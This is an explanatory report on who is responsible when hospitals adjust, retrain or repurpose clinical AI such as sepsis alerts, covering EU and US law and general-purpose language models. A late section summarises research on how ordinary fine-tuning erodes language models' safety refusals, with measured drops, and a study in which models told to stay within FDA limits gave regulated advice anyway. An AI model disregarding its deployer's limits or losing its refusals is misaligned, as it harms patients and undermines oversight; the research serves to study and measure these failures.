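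A hospital must show that no equivalent device would be adequate, which is hard if it only wants a slightly better alert. It needs evidence that the standard version performs inadequately on its own patients and that competing products would not solve the problem. The ban on transfers also prevents hospitals in one group from sharing a modified model under these rules if they are separate legal entities.

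The in-house rules could also affect a hospital's position under the AI Act. A medical device is high-risk under that act only if it needs a third-party conformity assessment, and devices that qualify for the in-house rules do not need one. A hospital could therefore argue that its modified alert is no longer high-risk, so the hospital has not become the provider of a high-risk system. This argument follows from the wording, but accepting it would leave a retrained sepsis model with less oversight than the original, and regulators may resist it.

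The table shows how the two laws would probably treat some of the changes a hospital might make.

| Change | AI Act | Medical Device Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a threshold that the provider assessed | The hospital remains a deployer | The manufacturer remains responsible |
| Choose a threshold outside the assessed range | The hospital becomes the provider if the change affects compliance | The hospital becomes the manufacturer if the change may affect compliance |
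| Retrain without the provider | The hospital probably becomes the provider | The hospital becomes the manufacturer, unless the in-house rules apply |
| Use an unaltered adult alert on children | The hospital breaks its duty to follow instructions, and may become the provider | The hospital becomes the manufacturer if this counts as changing the intended purpose |
| Turn staffing software into a sepsis alert | The hospital becomes the provider | The hospital has made a new device, and needs to follow the in-house rules or the full ones |

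The Commission may simplify this overlap by limiting some of the AI Act's requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. The 2026 amendments require it to specify those cases by 2 August 2027. It can limit Article 25 but not Article 26. For medical devices, the device rules might therefore partly replace the rules on who becomes the provider, but deployers would still have to follow instructions.

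### When an update disrupts linked systems

Both laws assume that somebody can point to the change that made a system less safe. CERRE's second example is a hospital where this is difficult. The hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors for its surgical patients:

- System A estimates the risk of death or major complications before an operation.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
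- System C warns of deterioration on the ward. Its alert threshold is tighter for patients in A's high-risk class and looser for those in the low-risk class.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimates.

The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so the recalibration is probably not a substantial modification.

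Suppose the old version of System A gave an 80-year-old a risk of 12%, and the hospital classes anyone at 10% or above as high-risk. The new version gives the same patient 8%, which is closer to the truth. The patient moves into the low-risk class, so System B becomes less cautious and System C raises an alert only when vital signs are worse. But C's vendor may have tested this looser threshold on a low-risk group with few people of this age. If so, the improvement to A has made C less safe for this patient, even though C hasn't changed.

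None of the four vendors seems to have made a substantial modification, and the hospital has only installed an update. CERRE says it is not obvious where the modification lies or how to divide responsibility between the vendors and the hospital that connected their products. One could treat the linked systems as a single system with the hospital as its provider. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's summary, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines consider linked systems together when they serve a high-risk purpose, but only to decide whether a system is high-risk, not who is responsible for it.

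The hospital still has to monitor each system under Article 26, and it may be the only party that can see all four. It would be sensible to test C with A's new scores before accepting the update.

### When the rules apply

Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the device industry's trade body wanted to handle the AI requirements through device law alone, but medical technology did not get the exemption that industrial AI did.

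The act will apply to systems already on the market before these dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The amending law explains that the date the first unit went on the market counts, so a vendor can keep selling an unchanged model after August 2028 without meeting the new requirements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could encourage vendors and hospitals to leave old models unchanged even when retraining would make them safer.

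As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have published guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE was still waiting for them in June. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and cover only whether a system is high-risk. They leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. The amended act calls for guidance on Articles 25 and 26. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

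CERRE recommends that the guidelines exclude routine updates from the definition of substantial modification, possibly with a periodic check on whether many small changes have added up to a large one. This would suit hospitals that recalibrate their systems often, as well as technology companies. CERRE discloses that its series of papers received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

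### Off-label devices in Britain

British guidance on off-label devices is less concerned with who counts as the manufacturer. *Off-label use of a medical device* warns users in England, Scotland and Wales that they or their employers could face civil claims if an off-label use injures a patient. It does describe one case in which a company effectively becomes the manufacturer, which is when it re-sterilises single-use devices. (In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive addresses compensation separately.)

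The guidance allows for occasional cases where staff have no suitable device and must modify one or use it for a purpose other than its intended one. Staff should weigh the risks and benefits for the patient, document a risk assessment, take precautions and review the assessment at suitable intervals. They must also tell the patient about the off-label use during the consent procedure and note it in the patient's records.

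These steps, like the American protection for practitioners, suit a decision about one patient better than software that scores every patient on a ward. A hospital could assess the risks of running an adult sepsis alert on children, but it could hardly discuss consent with every family before the first score appeared.

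## Who is liable when an override harms a patient?

In the United States, an injured patient can sue the clinician, the hospital or the developer. An override makes the hospital a more likely target and gives the developer extra defences. How much blame would shift is unclear, because American courts do not appear to have decided a case about a hospital that departed from an AI system's intended use, so lawyers have to reason from older cases about drugs, implants and ordinary software. The European Union has a specific rule for anyone who modifies a product, but it takes effect only on 9 December 2026.

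### Negligence claims against clinicians and hospitals

To win a negligence claim, a patient must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached that duty, and injured them as a result. A doctor breaches it by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done with the same resources.

AI has probably not changed that standard much so far. A doctor who gives standard treatment is normally safe from liability, even if they ignored a correct alert. A doctor who abandons standard treatment because of a wrong recommendation and injures the patient is probably liable. Juries may be more forgiving. In an experiment with 2,000 people, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer found that potential jurors mostly thought doctors should not be liable for following an AI system's non-standard advice.

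Hospitals, rather than individual doctors, make most override decisions. A hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees. Most nurses are employees, but many doctors are independent contractors, though the hospital can still be liable for a contractor whom the patient reasonably believed was acting for it. If a hospital committee raises an alert threshold and a nurse is therefore never alerted to a patient who is getting worse, the nurse and the doctor on duty may both have done nothing wrong. The patient would then have to challenge the hospital's decision to raise the threshold.

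American law allows such claims, but their scope is unclear. Hospitals must take reasonable care to check that their doctors are competent, before appointing them and periodically afterwards, and a court could extend that duty to software. The closest precedent may be *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico case about defective jaw implants. The appeals court refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for a product that the surgeon had chosen. It did not decide whether the hospital had been negligent in not investigating the implants, but it warned against a duty that would only make hospitals repeat the FDA's work with less data. That reasoning protects a hospital less if the FDA never reviewed the model, and hardly at all if the hospital has retrained it, since nobody else has data on the new version.

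Causation may be the hardest thing for the patient to prove. Suppose an alert flags 50 of every 100 patients who deteriorate, and only 24 after the hospital raises the threshold, about the same drop as in the Yale figures for the EDI. The alert now misses 76 patients, but it would have missed 50 of them at the old threshold. Only the other 26 can blame the change, and the stored scores will usually show whether a patient is one of them. The patient must then prove that an alert would have led to earlier treatment and a better outcome, which is harder. At Michigan, most of the septic patients that ESM v1 missed got timely antibiotics anyway.

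### Product liability claims against developers

Product liability can make the seller of a defective product pay even if the seller was careful. The defect can be in the design, the manufacture of a particular unit, or the warnings. For example, if a developer trained a model mostly on white patients and did not disclose this, a Black patient for whom the model gave a wrong result might allege both a defective design and a failure to warn.

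Few patients have succeeded with such claims against healthcare software companies. Most courts have treated the software as a service that supports a doctor's decision, rather than as a product. The patient may then have to prove that the developer was negligent.

FDA review protects some developers from claims under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked claims about the safety of devices that had passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest process. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it allowed claims about a device cleared through the 510(k) process, because FDA reviewers using that process assess equivalence more than safety. Most AI devices were also cleared through 510(k), so patients can usually sue their developers. The Supreme Court has not decided whether patients can bring such claims about devices authorised through a third process, De Novo, which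 the FDA used for the Sepsis ImmunoScore.

### The defences an override gives the developer

A developer can argue that the hospital substantially altered the product. The classic statement of American product liability, Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, covers only products that reach the user "without substantial change in the condition in which" the seller sold them. Courts have applied similar reasoning to changes that customers make after delivery. Retraining a model is such a change. The argument is weaker if the change did not contribute to the injury, as when a hospital raises the threshold but the harm comes from a bug in how the software reads temperatures. In many states, the argument fails if the developer should have foreseen the change, so a developer that supplies a retraining tool would struggle to make it against a hospital that used the tool.

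Misuse is the equivalent defence for off-label use, and it also depends largely on what the developer could foresee. A developer might not expect a manager to ration intensive care beds by sepsis score. But after hospitals had published studies of the EDI in COVID-19 patients, Epic could hardly have claimed that its use in those patients was unforeseeable.

The third defence is the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a company that makes drugs or medical devices can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient. Suppose a hospital displays ESM v2 scores from the first hour for patients with no blood count, although Epic tells hospitals to disregard them. If a doctor relies on one of those scores and a patient is injured, Epic could argue that it had warned the hospital.

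The doctrine fits hospital software imperfectly because it depends on a doctor reading the warning and weighing it for a particular patient. The people who read a model's documentation are often administrators and data staff, so the doctor who receives the alert may never have seen the warning. A court could decide that warning the hospital was enough, which would leave the hospital responsible for passing the warning on, or it could expect the developer to put the warning on the screen.

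### Departing from the instructions, and following them

A developer's instructions are good evidence of how a careful person would use its product, so a patient's lawyer will cite any departure from them. In *Mulder v. Parke Davis* (1970), a case about an antibiotic, Minnesota's Supreme Court held that a doctor's deviation from the manufacturer's recommendations is prima facie evidence of negligence if medical testimony links it to the injury. The doctor then loses unless they can justify the decision. Other courts give instructions less weight and rely more on expert witnesses.

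Doctors can often justify off-label use of a drug by pointing to published studies and to colleagues who prescribe it the same way, but this is harder with AI. *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) argues that clinicians may be unable to make a fully informed decision to use an AI device off-label, because they are not specialists in how such systems behave. A hospital with good local test results would be in a much stronger position than a doctor who assumed that an adult model would work on teenagers.

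A deployer can also be negligent by following the developer's instructions. Suppose a hospital tests a sepsis alert on its own patients and finds that it misses two-thirds of cases, as ESM v1 did at Michigan. If the hospital changes nothing and a patient's sepsis goes unnoticed, the test report shows that the hospital knew about the problem. The hospital could argue that it used the developer's recommended threshold, but that defence would be weak against its own data.

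The hospital would not automatically lose. An alert that catches a third of cases may be better than none, as long as staff don't assume a patient is fine because no alert went off. The patient's case would be stronger if the hospital had told nurses to rely on the alert or had cut back other checks because of it.

It is becoming riskier for a hospital to skip testing in order to avoid creating a damaging report. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommends in its guidance that health care organisations validate AI tools before deployment and monitor them afterwards, according to a summary on Mondaq. The guidance is not law, but a patient's expert could cite it as evidence of what careful hospitals do. As more hospitals follow it, failing to test will look more like negligence.

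### Who pays under the contract

Contracts can change who ultimately pays, for example through an indemnity, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. Digital Diagnostics, which sells an AI system that detects eye disease in people with diabetes, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries caused by its system. Accepting liability is a useful signal of quality because a company that expected many errors could not afford to do so.

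Health records companies have often used "hold harmless" clauses in their contracts to shift liability to hospitals and clinicians, even when those customers had followed the vendor's instructions exactly. Ross Koppel and David Kreda described these clauses in a 2009 JAMA article. A hospital with such a contract has little protection to lose by overriding the developer.

If a developer does offer an indemnity, an override may cancel it, depending on the contract's wording. Software suppliers commonly exclude claims that arise from a customer's modifications or from use outside the documentation. Suppose a hospital adds its own formula to rescale a model's scores, and a patient is later injured because a faulty update from the developer stopped all alerts for a night. The developer still pays if the contract excludes claims only "to the extent caused by" a modification. But if the contract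 withdraws the indemnity from any customer that has modified the software, the hospital pays, even though its formula didn't cause the injury.

These terms bind only the hospital and the developer. The patient did not sign the contract and can still sue either of them.

### The federal rule on discriminatory tools

American hospitals also have a duty to check whether their decision tools discriminate. This duty comes from 45 CFR 92.210, part of a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which applies to health programmes that receive federal money. CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces the regulation, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through such tools. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics, and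 then to reduce the risk of discrimination.

Section 92.210 is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The Federal Register (2026) does not list section 92.210 among the affected provisions and confirms that the other provisions remain in force. The federal health department, HHS, said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections concerning race, age, disability and the unaffected aspects of sex discrimination.

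It is less clear whether the rule covers unintended discrimination. In July 2026, HHS amended its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act to remove liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice harms one group more than another without any intent to discriminate. LeadingAge (2026), an association of aging-services providers, notes that the change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital could argue that unintended racial disparities no longer count as discrimination under Section 1557 either. The administration's policy is to end disparate-impact liability wherever it can, so enforcement over such disparities is unlikely for now.

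The hospital's duty to look for risky inputs does not depend on proof of intent or on whether it has overridden anything. The duty covers a sepsis model that uses the patient's age, even if the hospital follows every instruction. But overrides can add to the risk. A hospital that recalibrates a model separately for one ethnic group has in effect added race as an input, and would need to be able to explain why.

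### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

European patients will soon be able to bring a claim without having to prove negligence. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Its 1985 predecessor still governs older products. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, which removes an obstacle that American patients still face.

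The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Courts can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the defendant fails to do so. They will also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions, but a hospital that retrained a model and kept no test results would struggle to do so.

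Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then makes it available on the market or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. A modification stays within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it, so the developer is still liable for a version that a hospital tuned using the developer's own procedure. Leaving the software open to changes is probably not enough to count as consent, since, according to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer does not control a third party's add-on merely by making it technically possible.

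Blaming the hospital helps a developer less than it would in the United States. If a defect in the developer's product and a mistake by the hospital together injure a patient, the developer owes the patient full compensation and can only try to recover some of it from the hospital afterwards. No contract can limit what the developer owes the patient. Its best defence is that the product was probably not defective when it left the developer's control.

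### Ampovska's line between retraining and off-label use

Ampovska, in *From user to manufacturer* (2026), argues that a hospital can become the manufacturer of a model by retraining it, but not by using it off-label. On this view, a modification is substantial only if it actually transforms the product. A doctor who uses unaltered software for a new purpose may be negligent under national malpractice law, but is not strictly liable.

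Ampovska illustrates this with a hospital that buys a system for finding lung nodules on CT scans. The radiologists worry about its accuracy in their mostly elderly patients, so they retrain it on 5,000 local scans. Six months later it misses a nodule in a 72-year-old, whose cancer progresses. Ampovska concludes that the hospital is liable as the manufacturer, because the original manufacturer had not foreseen the retraining in its risk assessment and the retraining introduced a bias that increased the risk.

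A real hospital would dispute the last point. Suppose the original system finds 80 of every 100 nodules and the retrained one finds 88. The hospital would say that it had reduced the risk. But if the original would have found 4 of the 12 nodules that the new version misses, those 4 patients could say that the retraining had created a new hazard for people like them. Ampovska relies on the test in the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which requires a changed hazard, a new hazard or a higher level of risk, and it is not clear how that test treats a change that helps most patients and harms a few. (That regulation is mainly about consumer products, so a court might not apply it to hospital software at all.)

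The other 8 patients raise a different problem, because the original system would have missed their nodules too. Article 11 excuses a modifier if the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. Retraining can change every weight in a neural network, so there may be no unaffected part. The hospital could then be liable for an error the original system already made. A hospital that only added a rescaling formula would have a better chance of being excused, because the original model would be unchanged.

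A hospital could also argue that it never put the retrained system "into service". The directive defines this as the first use of a product that has not already been placed on the market, and the developer had placed the original on the market years before. Ampovska would presumably answer that a substantially modified product counts as new, as the preamble indicates. An older case supports holding hospitals liable for products they make and use themselves. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish public hospital made a defective fluid for flushing a donor kidney, and the fluid ruined the kidney. The EU's Court of Justice held that the hospital had put the fluid into circulation by using it, even though the hospital never sold it and the patient paid nothing. The point remains arguable because the court was applying the 1985 directive, which did not contain the definition of "into service".

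Ampovska's claim about off-label use is harder to reconcile with the Medical Device Regulation. The first test for a substantial modification under the Product Liability Directive is whether it counts as substantial under EU or national safety law, which Ampovska says includes the device regulation. Article 16 of that regulation also covers a change of intended purpose, as does the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification. If these tests apply under the directive, a hospital might become strictly liable without changing the software.

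Ampovska could reasonably reply that the directive's definition begins with "a modification of a product", and that Article 16 lists changing the purpose and modifying the device separately, which suggests that they are different things. Ampovska's other argument is weaker because it relies on the activities that Article 16 excludes, such as translating the instructions and changing the outer packaging, which have little to do with off-label use. Ampovska also makes the distinction less clear by concluding that a hospital can go from off-label use to modification by integrating a system into clinical workflows in ways that alter its safety, which may not involve any change to the software.

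The argument is most convincing when a doctor makes an exception for one patient. A written policy of running an adult sepsis alert on every child looks much more like giving the device a new purpose. Even then, an injured patient would still have to persuade a court that a new purpose alone counts as a modification.

National laws may not resolve this. The German government's draft of December 2025 uses the directive's fallback definition, which covers unforeseen changes to a product's performance, purpose or type that alter or increase the hazard. The European Justice Forum wants the German law to count only significant changes in risk, which would protect hospitals that make small adjustments. But the directive generally prohibits member states from making its strict liability rules stricter or more lenient, so the EU's Court of Justice will probably have to decide which changes count.

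### Likely outcomes for four common decisions

In this table, "strict" means that the patient does not have to prove carelessness, though they still have to prove a defect.

| Act | Likely defendant | Standard of fault | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a threshold within the developer's limits | The hospital if it chose carelessly; the developer if the product was defective | Negligence for the hospital; strict for the developer in the EU, often negligence in the US | The principles are fairly clear, but there are no decided AI cases |
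| Off-label use of an unaltered system | The clinician or the hospital | Negligence; possibly strict in the EU if the hospital adopts a new purpose as policy | Fairly settled for one doctor and one patient, unsettled for a whole ward |
| Local retraining without the developer's consent | The hospital | Negligence in the US; strict in the EU if the modification is substantial | Unsettled, especially if the new version is better on average |
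| Continued use after a failed local test | The hospital, and the developer if the product was defective | Negligence for the hospital; strict for the developer in the EU, often negligence in the US | Knowledge of a fault clearly counts against the hospital, but no court has decided how bad the result must be |

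## What changes when the system is a general-purpose language model?

A sepsis model has one purpose, so a hospital can check its alerts against the patients who turned out to have sepsis. A general-purpose language model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, writes text in reply to almost any request. The same model can draft a discharge letter, suggest a diagnosis and rank job applicants. The developer's usage policy forbids some uses and sets conditions for others, but the developer does not usually state a patient group, a threshold or a sensitivity for any of these tasks.

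An override is easier to make and harder to notice when the system is a general-purpose language model. A doctor only has to type a different question to use the model for a new purpose, whereas a hospital would have to connect ESM v2's score to a new decision.

### Usage policies as intended use

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from offering tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also forbid automating high-stakes medical or employment actions without human review. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, is more detailed. It allows customers to use Claude to diagnose conditions, recommend treatments and interpret test results if a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation reviews it first. Someone must also tell the patient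 that AI helped produce the recommendation.

These conditions govern how people use the model, but they don't require evidence that it is accurate. The manager who rationed intensive care beds by sepsis score was clearly using the score off-label. Yet Anthropic allows "setting triage or waitlist priority" under these conditions, so the manager could ask Claude to rank the same patients if a doctor reviewed the ranking and staff told the patients that AI was used. That would comply with the policy even if nobody had measured how well Claude ranks patients for intensive care. Compliance with a usage policy is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than compliance with a sepsis model's intended use.

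The conditions also have gaps. Anthropic does not require review of summaries and internal drafts that are not themselves recommendations, but a summary that omits a patient's falling blood pressure could mislead a doctor as badly as a wrong diagnosis.

A usage policy can also change while the hospital's use stays the same. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company revises its policy every year, so a use that complied last year may be an override this year. But some deployers can negotiate. OpenAI grants selected partners exceptions for particular uses, and Anthropic tailors its restrictions for some government customers.

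### Healthcare products and medical disclaimers

Both companies sell products for healthcare. OpenAI (2026) launched ChatGPT for Healthcare on 8 January with eight named health systems, including Cedars-Sinai and Boston Children's Hospital. Since September, hospitals have been able to connect it to their Epic records, so clinicians can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit or which laboratory results to review.

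Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare three days after OpenAI launched its product (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features*). Anthropic says Claude for Healthcare lets health care providers and insurers use Claude "for medical purposes". For example, Claude can compare a request for insurance approval with the patient's records and the coverage rules, or sort patients' messages by urgency.

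OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) seem to contradict its marketing. They state that OpenAI does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating patients. But the announcement of ChatGPT for Healthcare shows the product giving a neurologist a table of possible diagnoses, with likelihoods, for a patient whose thinking has declined after a stroke. The announcement also says the product's cited sources help patients "get to the right diagnosis and treatment sooner".

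In American law, advertising is evidence of a product's intended use, so the disclaimer may not settle what that use is. Martin and Peile make a similar argument in *AI in Medicine* about ChatGPT Health, a consumer product from OpenAI. They think its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms, and that the FDA should regulate it as a device.

OpenAI has a better defence for the hospital product. The product's terms tell clinicians to use their own judgement rather than rely primarily on the output, and not to use the product to analyse medical images, heart tracings or genomic sequences. These limits closely follow the FDA's criteria for decision support software that does not count as a medical device.

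Staff can go outside those criteria in the middle of a conversation, without anyone changing the software or approving a new use. Suppose a nurse asks for a summary of a patient's morning, which is fine, and then asks whether the patient is developing sepsis. The FDA treats software that answers the second question for urgent care as a device. If the model bases its answer on hourly readings from a monitor, the nurse may also have broken OpenAI's rule against analysing patterns from such equipment.

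*How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* draws a practical line between a tool that helps with documentation by finding passages and drafting text for a person to sign, and one that looks like a medical device because it writes data directly into the record or proposes orders ready to carry out. Hospitals could enforce that distinction through software permissions, but the permissions would not catch the nurse's question, because a model can give a diagnosis in ordinary text.

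### Can instructions keep a model within its limits?

A hospital might try to solve this by telling the model what not to do. Most products let the deployer write instructions that the model receives before each conversation, such as "do not give a specific diagnosis". In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) instructed two popular models to comply with the FDA's guidance and then presented them with clinical scenarios. Both models readily gave the kind of advice that the FDA would regulate as a device function.

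Those models are now more than two years old, and current ones may follow such instructions better. But an instruction is still less binding than a rule in the software. If an alert threshold is set at 25, a score of 24 cannot trigger an alert, whereas a language model weighs an instruction along with the clinician's question and the patient's record. If a doctor describes an emergency and asks what to do, the instruction conflicts with the request, and the developer has also trained the model to be helpful.

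A refusal would not obviously be better for the patient, either. Weissman and colleagues tested whether the models stayed within a regulatory category, not whether their advice was good.

### What the developers have tested

OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians evaluated answers based on connected patient records in 27 clinical uses, including medication reviews and handoff summaries. Across 4,363 ratings, they judged 99.1% of answers safe.

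That is a good result, but it is less useful to a hospital than it looks. In about 39 ratings, physicians did not judge the response safe, and a hospital generating 5,000 summaries a day at the same rate would get about 45 unsafe ones daily. Each use also received only about 160 ratings on average, too few to detect rare but serious errors in that use. Physicians who rate a response judge it against the patient's record, whereas a test of a sepsis model compares its output with what later happened to the patient.

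Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that OpenAI also has a benchmark of common clinician conversations. OpenAI says GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access on that benchmark. Evidence from real care is scarcer, though OpenAI cites a study with Penda Health in which an assistant built on its models reduced diagnostic and treatment errors in routine primary care. That study supports using a similar assistant in similar clinics, but it doesn't establish a baseline for sepsis on a hospital ward.

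OpenAI has left that work to its customers. A November 2024 version of its healthcare contract requires them to test the services' accuracy in their own uses. The contract also disclaims responsibility for any diagnosis or treatment and caps OpenAI's liability under it at the greater of $1 million or three times the customer's payments over the previous year.

A hospital could do such a test for one task, for example by giving the model 1,000 past records, asking which patients were about to develop sepsis, and calculating sensitivity and PPV as for any other alert. But the result would apply only to that wording of the question, that selection of data from the record and that version of the model. A hospital that tested ChatGPT for Healthcare at its launch tested GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since superseded. The oncology paper recommends that hospitals treat each new version rather like a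 change to the list of approved drugs, repeating the earlier tests and recording the decision to accept it.

### How harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as a hospital's own letters or consultations. It is the closest equivalent to retraining a sepsis model locally. If the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, using it counts as configuration, but it can still damage something the hospital was relying on.

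Before release, developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that later fine-tuning could weaken these refusals even when the new examples were harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises the explanations proposed since. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply. A refusal usually begins differently from an answer, so if every new example begins with a direct answer, the model may learn to begin that way even when a request is harmful. Another is that refusals depend on a small share of the model's weights, which fine-tuning can disturb by accident. A third is that the model tends to revert to behaviour from its original training, which involved far more data than its safety training.

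Recent measurements on medical models show that the loss can be large. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a small clinical assistant fine-tuned on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety over several turns of conversation, compared two medical models with the general models they were made from. Higher figures are better in every row.

| Model and measure | Before medical fine-tuning | After |
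|---|---|---|
| Clinical assistant, medical exam questions | 52.5% | 50.6% |
| Clinical assistant, harmful requests refused | 87.0% | 57.5% |
| Smaller Japanese-tested model, safety score | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| Larger Japanese-tested model, safety score | 6.40 | 4.85 |

The clinical assistant had lost a third of its refusals, but a hospital that checked only the exam score would have concluded that it was almost unchanged. One repair method brought refusals back up to 72.0% with little effect on the exam score, but in a separate run at full strength, it reduced refusals to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%.

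Fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models was consistently safer than the general models it was fine-tuned from, while three other families were less safe. In a fifth family, the effect depended on the model's size. The researchers conclude that developers can preserve safety but have to design for it.

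How much the loss matters depends on who uses the model. *SafeTune*'s assistant began to answer questions about making illegal drugs, which a ward pharmacist is unlikely to ask. But some patients using a chatbot may ask about overdoses or about stopping their medication. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) uses a test that is more relevant to a patient chatbot because it consists of requests patients might send.

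Measuring the change is also difficult. Researchers usually have another language model judge the answers. In that study, the judge agreed with clinicians on 88.8% of a sample, so a small change in the score might come from the judge. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) argues that a reliable estimate requires repeating the fine-tuning as well as the test, because results vary between runs. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends testing in every language the model will serve, even those absent from the new data, and having a native speaker read some of the answers. This would be expensive for a hospital whose patients speak a dozen languages.

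### Who becomes the provider in Europe?

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build on them. A deployer could become the provider of either.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a rough test for when a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model. The company becomes the provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute (the amount of calculation) used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

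Hardly any hospital will reach that threshold. *SafeTune*'s clinical assistant was based on one of the Llama 3.2 models, which Meta trained on up to 9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). For a model of a given size, compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a third of the original compute would be about 3 trillion tokens. If the 8,000 consultations averaged 500 tokens each, one pass through them would take 4 million, or about a millionth of the threshold. Because training on the consultations takes so little compute, and writing new instructions takes no training compute, the threshold is a poor guide to whether a change has made the model less safe.

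For systems, purpose is the deciding factor. Suppose a retailer connects a general-purpose assistant to its database of job applicants, instructs it to rank them, and has managers interview the top 20. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so under the change-of-purpose rule the retailer would become the provider from December 2027, even though it did not train the model. It would have to meet a provider's duties while knowing little about how the model was trained.

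The retailer could reply that hiring was always one of the assistant's purposes, which would make the developer the provider. The strength of that argument depends on the developer's documents. Anthropic's policy sets conditions for screening and ranking candidates, so a customer could say that the company foresaw the use and accepted it. Anthropic could answer that permitting a use is different from offering a product for it. In the CEE Legal Matters example, by contrast, Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, so the purpose is clearly the customer's. A clear ban like that may also excuse the developer from having to help the customer comply, while a policy that allows hiring under conditions probably would not.

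Informal use is harder to classify. If one employee pastes 50 CVs into Copilot against company rules, the company can argue that this was misuse and that it never adopted a new purpose. That argument is weaker if managers know about the practice and rely on the results. But if the argument succeeds, the applicants have been through a high-risk process for which nobody has done the work required of a provider, and the employee is not equipped to do it.

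Doctors already use language models in this way. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants described asking for diagnoses they might have missed, often after forming their own view. One said, "So I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." A trainee who asks for a second opinion probably doesn't turn the assistant into a medical device, any more than looking something up turns a textbook into one. A practice that told all its doctors to run every patient's symptoms through the assistant would find it much harder to deny giving the software a medical purpose.

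A hospital may not know which of these situations it is in. TechTarget reports that clinicians can sign up individually for ChatGPT for Clinicians even if their employer already has ChatGPT for Healthcare. Individual accounts do not connect to Epic records, so the model has only the patient details these clinicians choose to enter.

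## Who is better placed to decide, the developer or the deployer?

The law assigns responsibility for changes to an AI system, but it doesn't show whether the developer or the hospital is more likely to choose the right changes. The developer knows how it built and tested the model, and may have seen it run at hundreds of hospitals. The hospital knows its own patients and staff. Researchers and professional bodies disagree about how these decisions should be made. Some want hospitals to keep to the developer's specification, and others would leave the choice to clinicians. Others want hospitals to test every model repeatedly on their own patients, and some would allow only changes that the developer, the deployer and the regulator have agreed in advance.

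### The case for each position

In its 2023 guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, the European Society of Thoracic Imaging tells radiologists to use AI only as licensed. The society considers off-label use unethical because it may endanger patients. One of its examples is a department using a tool as a first reader when it was designed as a second reader, which checks a scan after the radiologist has read it.

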